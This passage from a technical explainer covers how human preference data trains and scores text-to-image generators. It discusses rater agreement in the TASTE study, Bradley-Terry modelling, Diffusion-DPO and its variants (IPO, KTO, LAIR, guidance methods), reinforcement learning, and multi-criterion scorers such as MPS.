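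One panel judged aesthetics: overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged fidelity to a written description: overall preference, colour accuracy, spatial accuracy and whether the requested text appeared correctly. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. For every prompt, each designer compared the four generators' images in pairs, and the six choices gave a ranking.

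Zhu and colleagues computed three statistics and compared each with what five raters would produce by ranking at random:

- Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs that both designers order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by six. It equals 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.
- The majority share is the fraction of the panel on the winning side of a pair: 0.6, 0.8 or 1.
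- The cycle rate is the fraction of prompts for which the panel's majorities contain a loop of three. Random raters produce one on 21.1% of prompts, according to a simulation.

| Panel and criterion | Mean tau | Mean majority share | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 0.744 | 0.150 |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 0.737 | 0.125 |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 0.734 | 0.087 |
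| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 0.103 | 0.723 | 0.138 |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 0.733 | 0.075 |
| Description: overall preference | 0.163 | 0.745 | 0.150 |
| Description: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 0.741 | 0.113 |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| Description: typography | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.062 |
| Random raters | 0 | 0.688 | 0.211 |

Zhu and colleagues give 0.625 as the average share of designers in the majority if they chose at random, but that is the probability of a 3-2 split. The distribution in their appendix gives an average of 0.688. The designers' agreement is therefore closer to chance than the paper's figure implies, though it remains above chance on every criterion.

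Designers agree only weakly on every criterion, and their agreement varies 2.2-fold between criteria. Tau is 0.103 for colour harmony, which means that two designers order a pair of images the same way 55% of the time. For the correctness of text, they do so 61% of the time. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to clearer professional rules for typography and layout than for colour. They also drew panels of the same size from older data and found a mean tau of 0.144 for rankings of sushi, 0.216 for film ratings and 0.302 for images from the four best generators in the HPSv2 test set.

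### What the cycle rates can rule out

Zhu and colleagues infer from these figures that the designers share a weak common order, with some individual noise. They argue that groups with opposing tastes would push the cycle rate above that of random raters, while a shared order would push it below. All nine rates are below 0.211, so they conclude that the data rule out both random raters and opposing groups.

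There is good evidence that the raters did not choose at random. Taken individually, five of the nine criteria have cycle rates that do not differ significantly from the random rate, but 80 prompts is a small sample. For example, 12 cycles in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 24%. Together, the nine criteria have 84 cycles in 720 prompts, while random raters would produce about 152. The results for tau and the majority share also reject random rating for every criterion.

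The case against factions is much weaker, because factions need not produce cycles. If 70% of designers rank the four images in one order and 30% in the reverse order, one side has a majority in any panel of five. The panel's majorities follow that side's ranking, so the cycle rate is zero. Such panels would have a mean tau of 0.16 and a mean majority share of 0.746, almost the same as the values for overall preference in the table. This population also fails the Bradley-Terry test. Each neighbouring pair splits 70 to 30, so images two places apart should split 84 to 16, but they also split 70 to 30.

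Comparing the rate of majority cycles with the rate under random rankings is also a poor way to separate the two explanations. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman treat random rankings as the worst case in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. Only a special kind of faction, such as the three groups that rank the options in rotation, produces more cycles.

Zhu and colleagues' data on agreement between individual designers are better evidence. In the aesthetics panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the description panel, one designer was in that pair on three of four criteria. Two stable camps of similar size would have produced a different pattern. But each panel had only five people, so a lone outlier could represent a sizeable minority.

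Cycles in a small panel do not refute a single utility either. Suppose each rater ranks images by drawing first place with probability proportional to each image's worth, then drawing second place the same way from the remaining images, and so on. The probability that one image ranks above another is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, and the population as a whole has no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a fixed panel of three or more such raters will still almost certainly produce a majority cycle if there are enough images and their worths stay within fixed bounds. Even with only three equally good images, three raters produce a cycle one time in 18.

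Zhu and colleagues found no cycles within any single designer's choices, whereas random answers would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets of four images. The designers were instructed to continue until their ranking was settled, which may have discouraged inconsistent answers. Still, the weak agreement seems to come mostly from differences between designers, as with Bradley's two pork tasters, and less from careless answers.

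A direct test would compare the votes with the predictions of a fitted Bradley-Terry model instead of with random votes. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of this kind, but it would need many more votes per pair than TASTE has. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time. A single utility then predicts that X beats Z 69% of the time. If the true share is also 60%, it would take about 300 votes on each of the three pairs for the departure from the model to be twice its standard error. Pooling many prompts reduces the number of votes needed for each, but five votes per pair provide almost no evidence about any one prompt.

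### Scoring images separately or together

Existing scorers did poorly on the designers' choices. Of nine systems that Zhu and colleagues tested without further training, HPSv2.1 did best, agreeing with the panel's majority on 54.3% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The dedicated scorers were at a disadvantage because they received only the paragraph on the design's purpose, while the designers also read the layout or style instructions. The six vision-language models received the full brief, but in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, they chose the same position after the two images were swapped.

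Zhu and colleagues then trained their own scorers. A frozen network turned the prompt and each image into lists of numbers, and small networks called heads learned to use these numbers to score the images for each criterion. Training used the Bradley-Terry loss with a learned temperature and gave more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed. The best head that scored images separately predicted the panel's majority choice on 58.3% of held-out pairs, and changing its size or regularisation made almost no difference. A head that received both images together reached 61.1%.

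| Predictor | All pairs | 5-0 votes | 4-1 votes | 3-2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images scored separately | 58.3% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 55.8% |
| Both images together | 61.1% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| One designer, as reported | 74.1% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The last row overstates how well one designer predicts the others, because it counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. In a 3-2 split, removing one of the three leaves the other four tied, and removing one of the two leaves a 3-1 majority against that designer. With half a point for a tie, a designer agrees with the other four on 30% of these pairs, and on about 60% of all pairs. If the held-out pairs have the same mix of splits as the full data, the joint head would score about 58% against four designers and the separate head about 56%. Both scores are much closer to a single designer's than the published comparison suggests.

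Zhu and colleagues attribute the joint head's advantage to a limit on separate scores. A separate head can only produce a difference between two numbers, one for each image. It cannot represent a rule such as "legible text decides the choice when only one image has it" if the weight of legibility depends on the other image. If the designers often followed such rules, no per-image utility would fit their choices.

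The 2.8-point gain is weak evidence for that conclusion. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many pairs they held out. If they held out a fifth of the 4,320 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. They also tried several designs on the same held-out data, and adding the criterion's name to the prompt cut the joint head's accuracy to 58.6%, erasing nearly all of the gain. A feature strong enough to override everything else should often sway the whole panel, so the gain should also appear on unanimous pairs. Instead, accuracy on those pairs fell, and the improvement came from pairs with a 4-1 or 3-2 vote.

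The joint head also differs from the separate one in its inputs, as well as in its ability to compare. Some of its inputs are simple differences between the two images' numbers, and a weighted sum of those is still one score minus another. Better inputs could therefore account for part of the gain without any interaction between the images. The underlying network was also frozen, so a separate head might fail because its input lacks the information it needs, even if each designer does have a utility for each image.

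### Mixtures of raters and general pairwise models

If differences between people cause the misfit, a developer can fit a mixture model, with separate utilities for each type of rater and an estimate of how common each type is. Such a model can fit the 30/70 example exactly. But according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types, and developers need rankings of three or more options. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is too little because it cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between strong, opposite views. Under some assumptions about how utilities depend on known features, two comparisons per person are enough.

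Both remedies use several linked answers from the same person, which anonymous single votes don't provide. TASTE keeps this link, as does *DesignPref* (2025), a collection of comparisons between mobile app screens made to study shared criteria and personal taste. Zhu and colleagues cite a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 among its 20 designers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A mixture model also has fewer votes for learning the preferences of each type of rater. A developer who trains one generator still has to decide how much each type should count, unless the generator adapts to the individual user.

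Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative, in which the reward model gives each option a distribution of utilities. One version outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, much as HPSv3 does. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the method detected a mixture of criteria that the data did not label. The model could explain 89% of the variation in utility from the answers when choices were based on helpfulness and 77% when they were based on harmlessness, but 53% when the two sets were combined. The normal-distribution version no longer requires log-odds to add up, but it still cannot represent a cycle, because the option with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of winning.

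General pairwise models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the general preference model, which gives each option a list of numbers instead of one score. A fixed operation combines two lists into a margin that changes sign when the options swap places. In the simplest version, each option is an arrow in a plane, and the margin for (a, b) against (c, d) is a × d - b × c. Three arrows of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, give a margin of about 0.69 at each step around the circle, so each option beats the next one two thirds of the time. This reproduces the cycle from the three groups of voters.

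*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests this model on cyclic preferences constructed from a collection of chatbot answers and reports that the model captures patterns a single score cannot. Because the cycles were constructed, the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary choices, let alone in choices between images.

The model processes each image only once, which takes less compute than running a network on every pair. As with such a network, there may be no overall winner, and the generator has no single score to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game in which two generators compete to produce the option that people would choose. In a perfect three-way cycle, the best strategy produces each option a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, with no exact ties and no penalty for leaving the reference model, the solution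 is a mixture if and only if no option beats all the others. Halpern and colleagues report that this approach also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility when each rater contributes one comparison. In practice, the developer has to train the generator against earlier versions of itself, and these opponents change as training proceeds.

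## Train the generator on preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO tunes a generator directly on preference pairs. It adapts the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss to diffusion models, which requires several approximations.

### From a reward to a ratio of likelihoods

Suppose first that every image x has a known reward r(x) for its prompt. Write p(x) for the probability that the tuned generator makes the image, and p_ref(x) for the reference model's probability. In these terms, the reward-model route maximises

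average of r(x) - β × average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x))

where both averages run over the tuned generator's images, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best possible generator is

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β × log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximises the objective.

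Suppose the reference model makes only two images, A and B, equally often, and the overall votes imply that B's utility is 0.20 higher. With β = 1, the best generator makes B 55% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, it makes B 88% of the time, so a weak penalty can turn a narrow majority among judges into a large majority of outputs.

Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible image. The derivation avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

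r(x) = β × log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β × log Z

Any generator p is therefore the best one for some reward, which the same formula gives with p in place of p*. This is the implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two images with the same prompt, so it cancels. (It would not cancel in a CrossPair, which has one image and two prompts.) Substituting the difference into the loss for reward models gives direct preference optimisation:

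loss = -log sigmoid(β × [log(p(winner)/p_ref(winner)) - log(p(loser)/p_ref(loser))])

Everything so far is exact if the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices. With unlimited votes and a network flexible enough to represent p*, minimising this loss gives the same generator as fitting a reward model and then maximising its score.

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

For a diffusion model, p(winner) takes too much computation to evaluate, so Lai and colleagues apply the argument to the whole path from pure noise to the finished image. The reward is assigned to a path, and the penalty measures how far the distribution over paths has moved. This penalty is at least as strict as before, because the divergence between paths is never smaller than the divergence between finished images. Each step depends only on the one before it, and both copies of the generator start from the same kind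 of noise. The log-ratio for a path is therefore the sum of the log-ratios for its T steps.

However, preference pairs contain only finished images, while the loss averages over all the paths by which the tuned generator could have reached each one. These paths are hard to sample because the generator runs from noise to image and cannot easily be made to end at a chosen image. The paths also change whenever training changes the generator.

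Applying Jensen's inequality twice simplifies the loss. Because -log sigmoid is convex, its average over several inputs is at least as large as its value at the average input. The first application moves the average over paths outside the function. The second replaces the sum over T steps with one randomly chosen step, multiplied by T. The result is a possibly loose upper bound on the original loss. If two equally likely steps have scaled margins of 4 and -2, the loss at the average margin is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 1.07.

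Because the paths are unknown, Diffusion-DPO makes a further approximation. The formulas in *Inversion-DPO* (2025) show that it draws the noisy versions of each image from the forward process, which adds noise to the finished picture. These would have the same distribution as the generator's own paths if the generator were perfectly trained. In practice the two distributions differ, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

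Each denoising step draws from a bell curve whose width is the same in both copies. Its log-ratio therefore reduces to a difference between squared errors, multiplied by a weight ω that depends on the amount of noise. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, note that developers often set this weight to a constant, which is one more approximation. The final loss is

loss = -log sigmoid(-βTω × [change in winner's error - change in loser's error])

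where each change is the tuned copy's denoising error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image. Lai and colleagues end with a simpler formula that leaves out the log-sigmoid. Diffusion-DPO as Wang and colleagues write it keeps the log-sigmoid, and so the gradient shrinks once the winner is well ahead.

Denoising errors vary with the amount and pattern of the noise. According to *Di3PO* (2026), standard implementations reduce this variation by using the same step and noise for both images. *Di3PO* hypothesizes that training also becomes more efficient when the two images look alike outside the region the developer wants to improve.

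### One pair in numbers

Suppose a judge chooses B, so B is the winner. At one noise level, the reference model's denoising error is 0.102 on B and 0.103 on A. The tuned copy starts with the same errors, which gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. Set the combined factor βTω to 500 and consider three possible results of training:

| Result | Error on B (winner) | Error on A (loser) | Margin | Loss |
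|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors fall | 0.096 | 0.101 | 2 | 0.127 |
| B's falls, A's rises | 0.100 | 0.105 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both errors rise | 0.104 | 0.109 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the middle row, the error on B changes by -0.002 and the error on A by +0.002. The margin is -500 × (-0.002 - 0.002) = 2, and the loss is -log sigmoid(2) = 0.127. In the last row, the generator has become worse at denoising both images, which suggests that it is less likely to make either of them. The loss is the same as in the middle row because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

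A larger factor β makes the sigmoid flatten sooner, so it keeps the generator closer to the reference model. At a β of 500, a relative change in error of 0.004 produces a margin of 2, and at 5,000, a change of 0.0004 produces the same margin. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) sets β to 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for the larger SDXL, following Wallace and colleagues.

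If the data contained all 100 overall votes on the bicycle pair, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.20, or a relative change of 0.0004 with a factor of 500. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does for a reward model. The penalty for moving away from the reference model enters this loss only through β, so with a single vote it doesn't ultimately limit how far the generator moves.

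The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Qwen-Image, a large generator, collected preference pairs. They generated several images per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators picked the best and the worst or reported that all were unsatisfactory. Some prompts also came with a reference picture, which could serve as the winner. Qwen-Image uses flow matching, so its loss compares errors in the predicted velocity instead of the predicted noise.

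### When the winner becomes less likely

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the case in the last row of the table while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss. The margin widened as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers tended to rise. They show sample images from up to 2,000 training steps alongside the error curves, and report that image quality can deteriorate as training continues.

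The same pattern appears in language models, where the likelihoods can be calculated exactly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both the chosen and the rejected answers became much less likely after preference training, including on test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this effect and describes it as a tendency to drive both probabilities toward zero.

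Both images in a pair show the same subject, so a change to the network that makes one harder to denoise often does the same to the other. Training can therefore raise the winner's error along with the loser's. In a network with only two weights, for example, the gradient might be (1, 0) for the winner's error and (2, 1) for the loser's. Training increases the margin, which is the loser's error minus the winner's, so it moves the weights in the direction (2, 1) - (1, 0) = (1, 1). A small step of size s raises the winner's error by s and the loser's by 3s. The margin improves, although the generator has become worse at denoising both images.

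Fu and colleagues' remedy multiplies the loser's gradient by a factor, λ. For small steps, the winner's error does not rise as long as

λ ≤ (winner's gradient · winner's gradient) / (winner's gradient · loser's gradient)

where the dot stands for the sum of the entrywise products. If the denominator is zero or negative, no limit is necessary. In the example, the limit is 1/2. The step then goes in the direction (0, 0.5), which leaves the winner's error unchanged and raises the loser's by 0.5s.

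Calculating this limit for all of a generator's weights would be too slow. Fu and colleagues instead use gradients with respect to the network's output and shrink λ by a preset safety margin. The guarantee they derive therefore holds only approximately for the method they run. They report better automated scores for preference, beauty and fit to the prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and a newer generator, Ovis-U1.

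Another option is to add the ordinary denoising loss on winners. With a weight of 100, the error of 0.104 in the last row would add 0.4 more to the loss than the 0.100 in the middle row, so the two results would no longer tie. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this term and a loss that compares images using a separate vision network, both computed only on winners.

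If the pairs come from older generators, a newer one may improve by moving away from both images, so a rise in the winner's error is not always harmful. Fu and colleagues' evidence is more worrying because sample quality also declined.

### A fixed target, or labels for single images

Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed target:

loss = (margin - target)²

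With IPO, training stops widening the margin once it reaches the target. Liu and colleagues describe IPO as a way to reduce overfitting to the preference data. If a share q of judges chose B, the best margin under IPO is target × (2q - 1). With a target of 2, that is 0.20 for a 55% vote, 1.6 for a 90% vote and 2 for a unanimous vote. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best margin is 0.20 for a 55% vote and 2.2 for a 90% vote, and a unanimous vote has no finite best margin.

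IPO does not stop the likelihood of winners from falling, because its loss also depends only on the margin. With a target margin of 2, the loss is zero in all three rows of the table.

Diffusion-KTO removes the need for pairs. Each image is labeled good or bad, and training raises the implicit reward of good images and lowers that of bad ones, relative to a common reference level. A developer can therefore use a thumbs-up button instead of asking for comparisons. But converting existing pairs into these labels loses information. If winners are labeled good and losers bad, the better of two poor images is labeled good and the worse of two excellent images is labeled bad.

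Diffusion-KTO nonetheless does well in automated tests. Wang and colleagues report an average ImageReward score of 0.594 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with it, against 0.354 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.165 without tuning. They tested generators released by each method's developers, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap.

### Diffusion LAIR: train on a scored list

Many prompts in Pick-a-Pic come with more than two images. Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, uses all of them at once. PickScore first scores every image for the prompt. A softmax then turns the N scores into shares that add up to 1:

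share of image i = exp(score i / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all N images

The weight w of an image is its share minus 1/N. Images with an above-average share have positive weights, the others have negative ones, and τ controls how strongly the best image dominates. With s for an image's implicit reward, measured as the reduction in denoising error compared with the reference model, the loss for one prompt is

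loss = -(sum of w × s) + (λ/N) × (sum of s²)

Here λ sets the strength of a penalty on large implicit rewards. The loss is lowest when each image has s = N × w/(2λ).

If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and τ and λ are both 1, their shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their weights are 0.332, -0.089 and -0.243. The targets for s are about 0.50, -0.13 and -0.36. LAIR sets a finite target for every image, while Diffusion-DPO sets none for the winner when each pair has one vote.

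These targets also separate the three results for the bicycle pair. LAIR's penalty is lowest for the middle row, where the error on B falls and the error on A rises by the same amount. The penalty is equal for the other two rows, so it discourages the generator from improving on both images as much as from getting worse on both.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the Parti-Prompts collection and the automated GenEval test. InPO is a variant that runs the sampler in reverse to find the noisy versions of an image that matter most for preferences.

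| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 21.243 | 0.165 | 42.42% |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 21.497 | 0.354 | 43.28% |
| with InPO | 21.735 | 0.720 | not reported |
| with Diffusion LAIR | 21.992 | 0.811 | 51.44% |
| SDXL, untuned | 22.425 | 0.776 | 55.05% |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 22.693 | 1.066 | 57.23% |
| with InPO | 22.723 | 1.045 | not reported |
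| with Diffusion LAIR | 22.765 | 1.104 | 59.16% |

LAIR's advantage is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and small on SDXL. On SDXL, its object-counting accuracy was 39.7%, below the untuned model's 42.8%, and two other methods had higher beauty scores. PickScore also supplied LAIR's training labels, so the PickScore comparison is biased in LAIR's favour. The GenEval result is more independent because GenEval does not measure human preference.

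LAIR differs from Diffusion-DPO in both its loss and its labels, and the table does not show how much each contributes. In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues replaced the full scores with only the identity of the best image in each list. The average ImageReward score fell from 0.811 to 0.780, but about 95% of the improvement over the untuned model remained. The sizes of the score gaps therefore added little.

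Keeping the full ranking but spacing the images evenly gave only 0.579, although a ranking contains more information than just which image is best. Even spacing gives the top image less weight in longer lists, which may partly explain the lower result. RankDPO, an earlier method for rankings that Wang and colleagues reimplemented in the same framework, reached 0.398.

Training on A100 GPUs took about 24 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 140 for SDXL. Wang and colleagues cite up to nearly five times as many GPU-hours for earlier methods on SDXL, even though those ran on faster H100s. Other methods that change the labels or the loss, such as CaPO and MCDPO, are designed for several criteria.

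### Use the tuned copy as a guide

Jiang and colleagues change how the tuned generator makes its images. They start from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt - estimate without prompt)

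where w is usually above 1. Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) applies this formula to preferences, with the reference model's estimate in place of the one without the prompt and the Diffusion-DPO copy's estimate in place of the one with it. If the reference model estimates 0.50 for one entry of the noise and the tuned copy estimates 0.52, a weight of 6 gives 0.62. The tuned copy needs only light training because guidance amplifies what it has learned. Jiang and colleagues used an effective learning rate about a twentieth of Wallace and colleagues'.

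Overfitting motivated their work. In a toy test, they trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, four labelled good and four bad. With Diffusion-DPO, the model missed the ideal distribution and, after long training, collapsed onto part of it.

A second version, contrastive PGD (cPGD), drops the Bradley-Terry loss. It trains one copy of the generator on winners and another on losers, each with the ordinary denoising loss. At every step, cPGD adds w times the difference between their estimates to the reference model's estimate. The copy trained on winners cannot lower its loss by getting worse at losers, so its training lacks the mechanism that makes the likelihood of winners fall under the Bradley-Terry loss.

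Jiang and colleagues compared methods by counting how often the tuned generator's image scored above the untuned one's. The table gives this rate averaged over six automated scorers and two sets of prompts. MaPO is a pairwise method that needs no reference model, and SPO trains auxiliary reward models while it tunes the generator.

| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
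| Diffusion-KTO | not reported | 69.9% |
| MaPO | 60.8% | not reported |
| SPO | 76.9% | 61.0% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO with PGD | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO with cPGD | 71.2% | 71.6% |

On SDXL, both versions of guidance beat Diffusion-DPO by about five points. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD alone only matches Diffusion-DPO, and Diffusion-KTO beats either version of guidance alone. Adding guidance to an already tuned generator raises the average in every combination in the table. Jiang and colleagues also report that their methods score higher than Diffusion-DPO while producing images that are more varied and closer to natural ones.

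A method can have a high average here and still do worse than the untuned model on one criterion. SPO has the highest average of the single methods on SDXL, but its images beat the untuned model's in only about a third of cases on CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

Guidance slows image generation. PGD doubles the time per image, and cPGD uses estimates from three networks, although Jiang and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the result. The guidance weight w also has to be chosen carefully, because scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell, and high weights made the pictures look less natural.

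### Train against a fitted score

With a reward model, the generator makes new images during training and learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning does this without the approximations behind Diffusion-DPO's loss. The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate, but the steps that produced it are recorded, and each step is sampled from a known normal distribution, so its probability can be calculated. The update makes those steps more likely if the image scored well and less likely if it scored badly.

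A common version compares each image with others for the same prompt. Suppose the generator makes four pictures of the bicycle, which score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting their mean of 0.7 gives the updates for the four paths weights of 0.5, 0.2, -0.3 and -0.4. It also removes the unknown constant in the scores for that prompt. The generator then makes four new pictures for the next round.

This method takes a lot of compute because it needs new images. Each update must wait for the generator to finish its denoising steps and for the reward model to score the results, which Wang and colleagues point out makes training hard to parallelize. Lai and colleagues add that the developer must keep several large networks in memory.

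Reward gradients give much more detailed feedback than one number per image, because they show how a small change to each part of the image would change the score. But training must store or recompute the intermediate results of every denoising step the gradient passes through. Ouyang and colleagues list several ways to save memory, such as backpropagating through only some of the steps, training a small set of added weights, or starting from a generator that needs few steps.

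Reward gradients can also damage the image. Ouyang and colleagues kept a generator's weights fixed and used PickScore's gradient to steer it while it made a picture. Weak steering made no visible difference, and strong steering produced visible artefacts. The gradient points toward a higher score, but people may not prefer the higher-scoring picture. The same mismatch causes over-optimisation when a generator trains against a reward model.

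### When developers choose each route

Training the generator directly on preference pairs suits a developer who has limited computing power and many pairs similar to the generator's own output. Jiang and colleagues describe direct preference optimisation as generally less robust than reinforcement learning, and say it tends to overfit and behave erratically on unfamiliar prompts.

A reward model is worth using when the generator must improve on prompts that nobody has annotated, or when the developer expects to tune several generators with the same scorer. Reinforcement learning suits pass-or-fail goals, such as whether the picture contains exactly three bicycles, because pass-or-fail tests have no useful gradient. Reward gradients are a better fit when the score is differentiable and the generator needs only a few steps.

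SPO's results are mixed evidence on whether updating the reward signal during training helps. Its average is almost 12 points higher than Diffusion-DPO's on SDXL but about 3 points lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both figures come from automated scorers.

Diffusion LAIR falls between the two routes. It uses a reward model, PickScore, but only to score a fixed collection of images once before training starts, so the generator doesn't have to make new ones. The drawback is that the scores cover only those images. If tuning leads the generator to make a new kind of picture, neither PickScore nor a human judge will have compared it with anything.

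## Fit a separate score for each criterion

A score fitted to the overall votes on the bicycle pair puts B slightly ahead, even though nine in ten people thought A followed the prompt better. A developer can keep that information by asking about each criterion and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each set of answers. On fidelity to the prompt, A leads by ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20. On beauty, B leads by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, and on detail by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The loss has the same form as before, with one term per criterion:

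loss = sum over criteria c of -log sigmoid(winner's score on c - loser's score on c)

The winner can change from term to term. Most people would pick A for fidelity and B for beauty and detail.

### Four ways to collect the judgements

Asking people to compare the images on each criterion is the most direct method, but there are three others. The results in this table are invented:

| Source of the judgement | Possible result for beauty | Does it give a Bradley-Terry score? |
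|---|---|---|
| Comparison on a named criterion | 60 of 100 people choose B | Yes |
| Rating of each image | A gets 3 out of 5, B gets 4 | Only after conversion to wins, losses and ties |
| Yes-or-no questions | "Are the colours beautiful?" No for A, yes for B | Only after fitting weights to comparisons |
| Existing model | A beauty predictor gives A 5.2 and B 6.1 | Only after fitting a scale to comparisons |

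*OneReward* (2025) uses comparisons to train image-editing models. Annotators pick the best and worst of four candidates for each criterion, so one image can be the best on one criterion and the worst on another. A single reward model learns from all these pairs, with the criterion named in its prompt. The model compares two images at a time because this kind of editing changes only a marked region, and a score for a single image would mostly reflect the unchanged background.

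Developers usually fix the list of criteria in advance. *DyCoRM* (2026) instead has the reward model first identify which criteria matter for the task, then compare the images on those. For example, the lettering might need checking in an image of a shop sign but not in a landscape. Raters also agree more on some criteria than on others, as the TASTE designers did, so some criteria need more votes.

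Unlike a comparison, ratings record the size of the gap between two images, so 5 against 1 is a wider gap than 3 against 2. But annotators use rating scales differently, and a difference in ratings is not a difference in log-odds, so a network trained to predict ratings does not output a Bradley-Terry utility. Converting the ratings to wins and losses allows the Bradley-Terry loss to be used but discards the size of the gap. Ratings can also shape a later overall judgement. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), ImageReward's annotators had to rank the images consistently with the ratings they had just given.

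Existing models can score images on some criteria without new annotation. CLIP's similarity between image and prompt can stand in for fidelity, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which takes only the image as input, can stand in for beauty. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), which introduces the training method MCDPO, uses both alongside human preference. To convert a difference in CLIP similarity into the probability that an image is chosen, a developer has to fit a scale factor, much like PickScore's learned temperature, to some human comparisons.

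### MPS: one network for several criteria

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large effort to fit human choices separately for each criterion. It introduced a dataset, MHP, and a scorer trained on it, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS).

MHP has 918,315 pairs made from 607,541 images and 66,389 prompts. The prompts cover seven categories, including characters, animals and food, and GPT-4 wrote extra prompts for the categories that had too few. Nine generators made the images. In 80% of pairs the two images come from different generators, and in the rest they come from the same generator with different settings. Three annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment (fidelity to the prompt) and overall quality. Inspectors checked a fifth of the annotations.

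The annotators gave each image a mark from 1 to 5 on every criterion. Zhang and colleagues averaged the marks and reduced them to a win, a loss or a tie, so a narrow lead and a wide one give the same label.

MPS starts from CLIP, which turns the prompt's words and the patches of the image into lists of numbers. A list of words also describes each criterion. For aesthetics, the words are light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For alignment, they are quantity, attributes, position, number and location. The network combines these inputs in three steps:

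1. It estimates how relevant each word of the prompt is to the criterion's words, and averages the estimates over those words.
2. It builds a condition mask, which is zero for prompt words above a relevance threshold and minus infinity for the others.
3. It lets each image patch take a weighted average of the prompt's words, where the weights are softmax(match between patch and word + mask).

A word with a mask of minus infinity gets a weight of zero. Suppose a patch of image B would give weights of 0.5 to "red", 0.3 to "bicycle" and 0.2 to "blue". If the mask for aesthetics removes "bicycle", the other two weights rise to 0.71 and 0.29. The network then scores the image by comparing the resulting list of numbers with a summary of the whole prompt, using the same calculation as PickScore. The summary also helps with short prompts in which no word is relevant to the criterion.

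Training applies a softmax to the two images' scores and compares the result with the label. With two images, the softmax equals the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so MPS learns a Bradley-Terry score for each criterion. Ties are treated as soft labels of one half.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each scorer picked the winner in MHP's test set, which has 10,000 pairs:

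| Scorer | Alignment | Aesthetics | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.7% | 68.1% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 69.4% | 82.9% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| ImageReward | 75.3% | 74.8% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
| PickScore | 70.9% | 71.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
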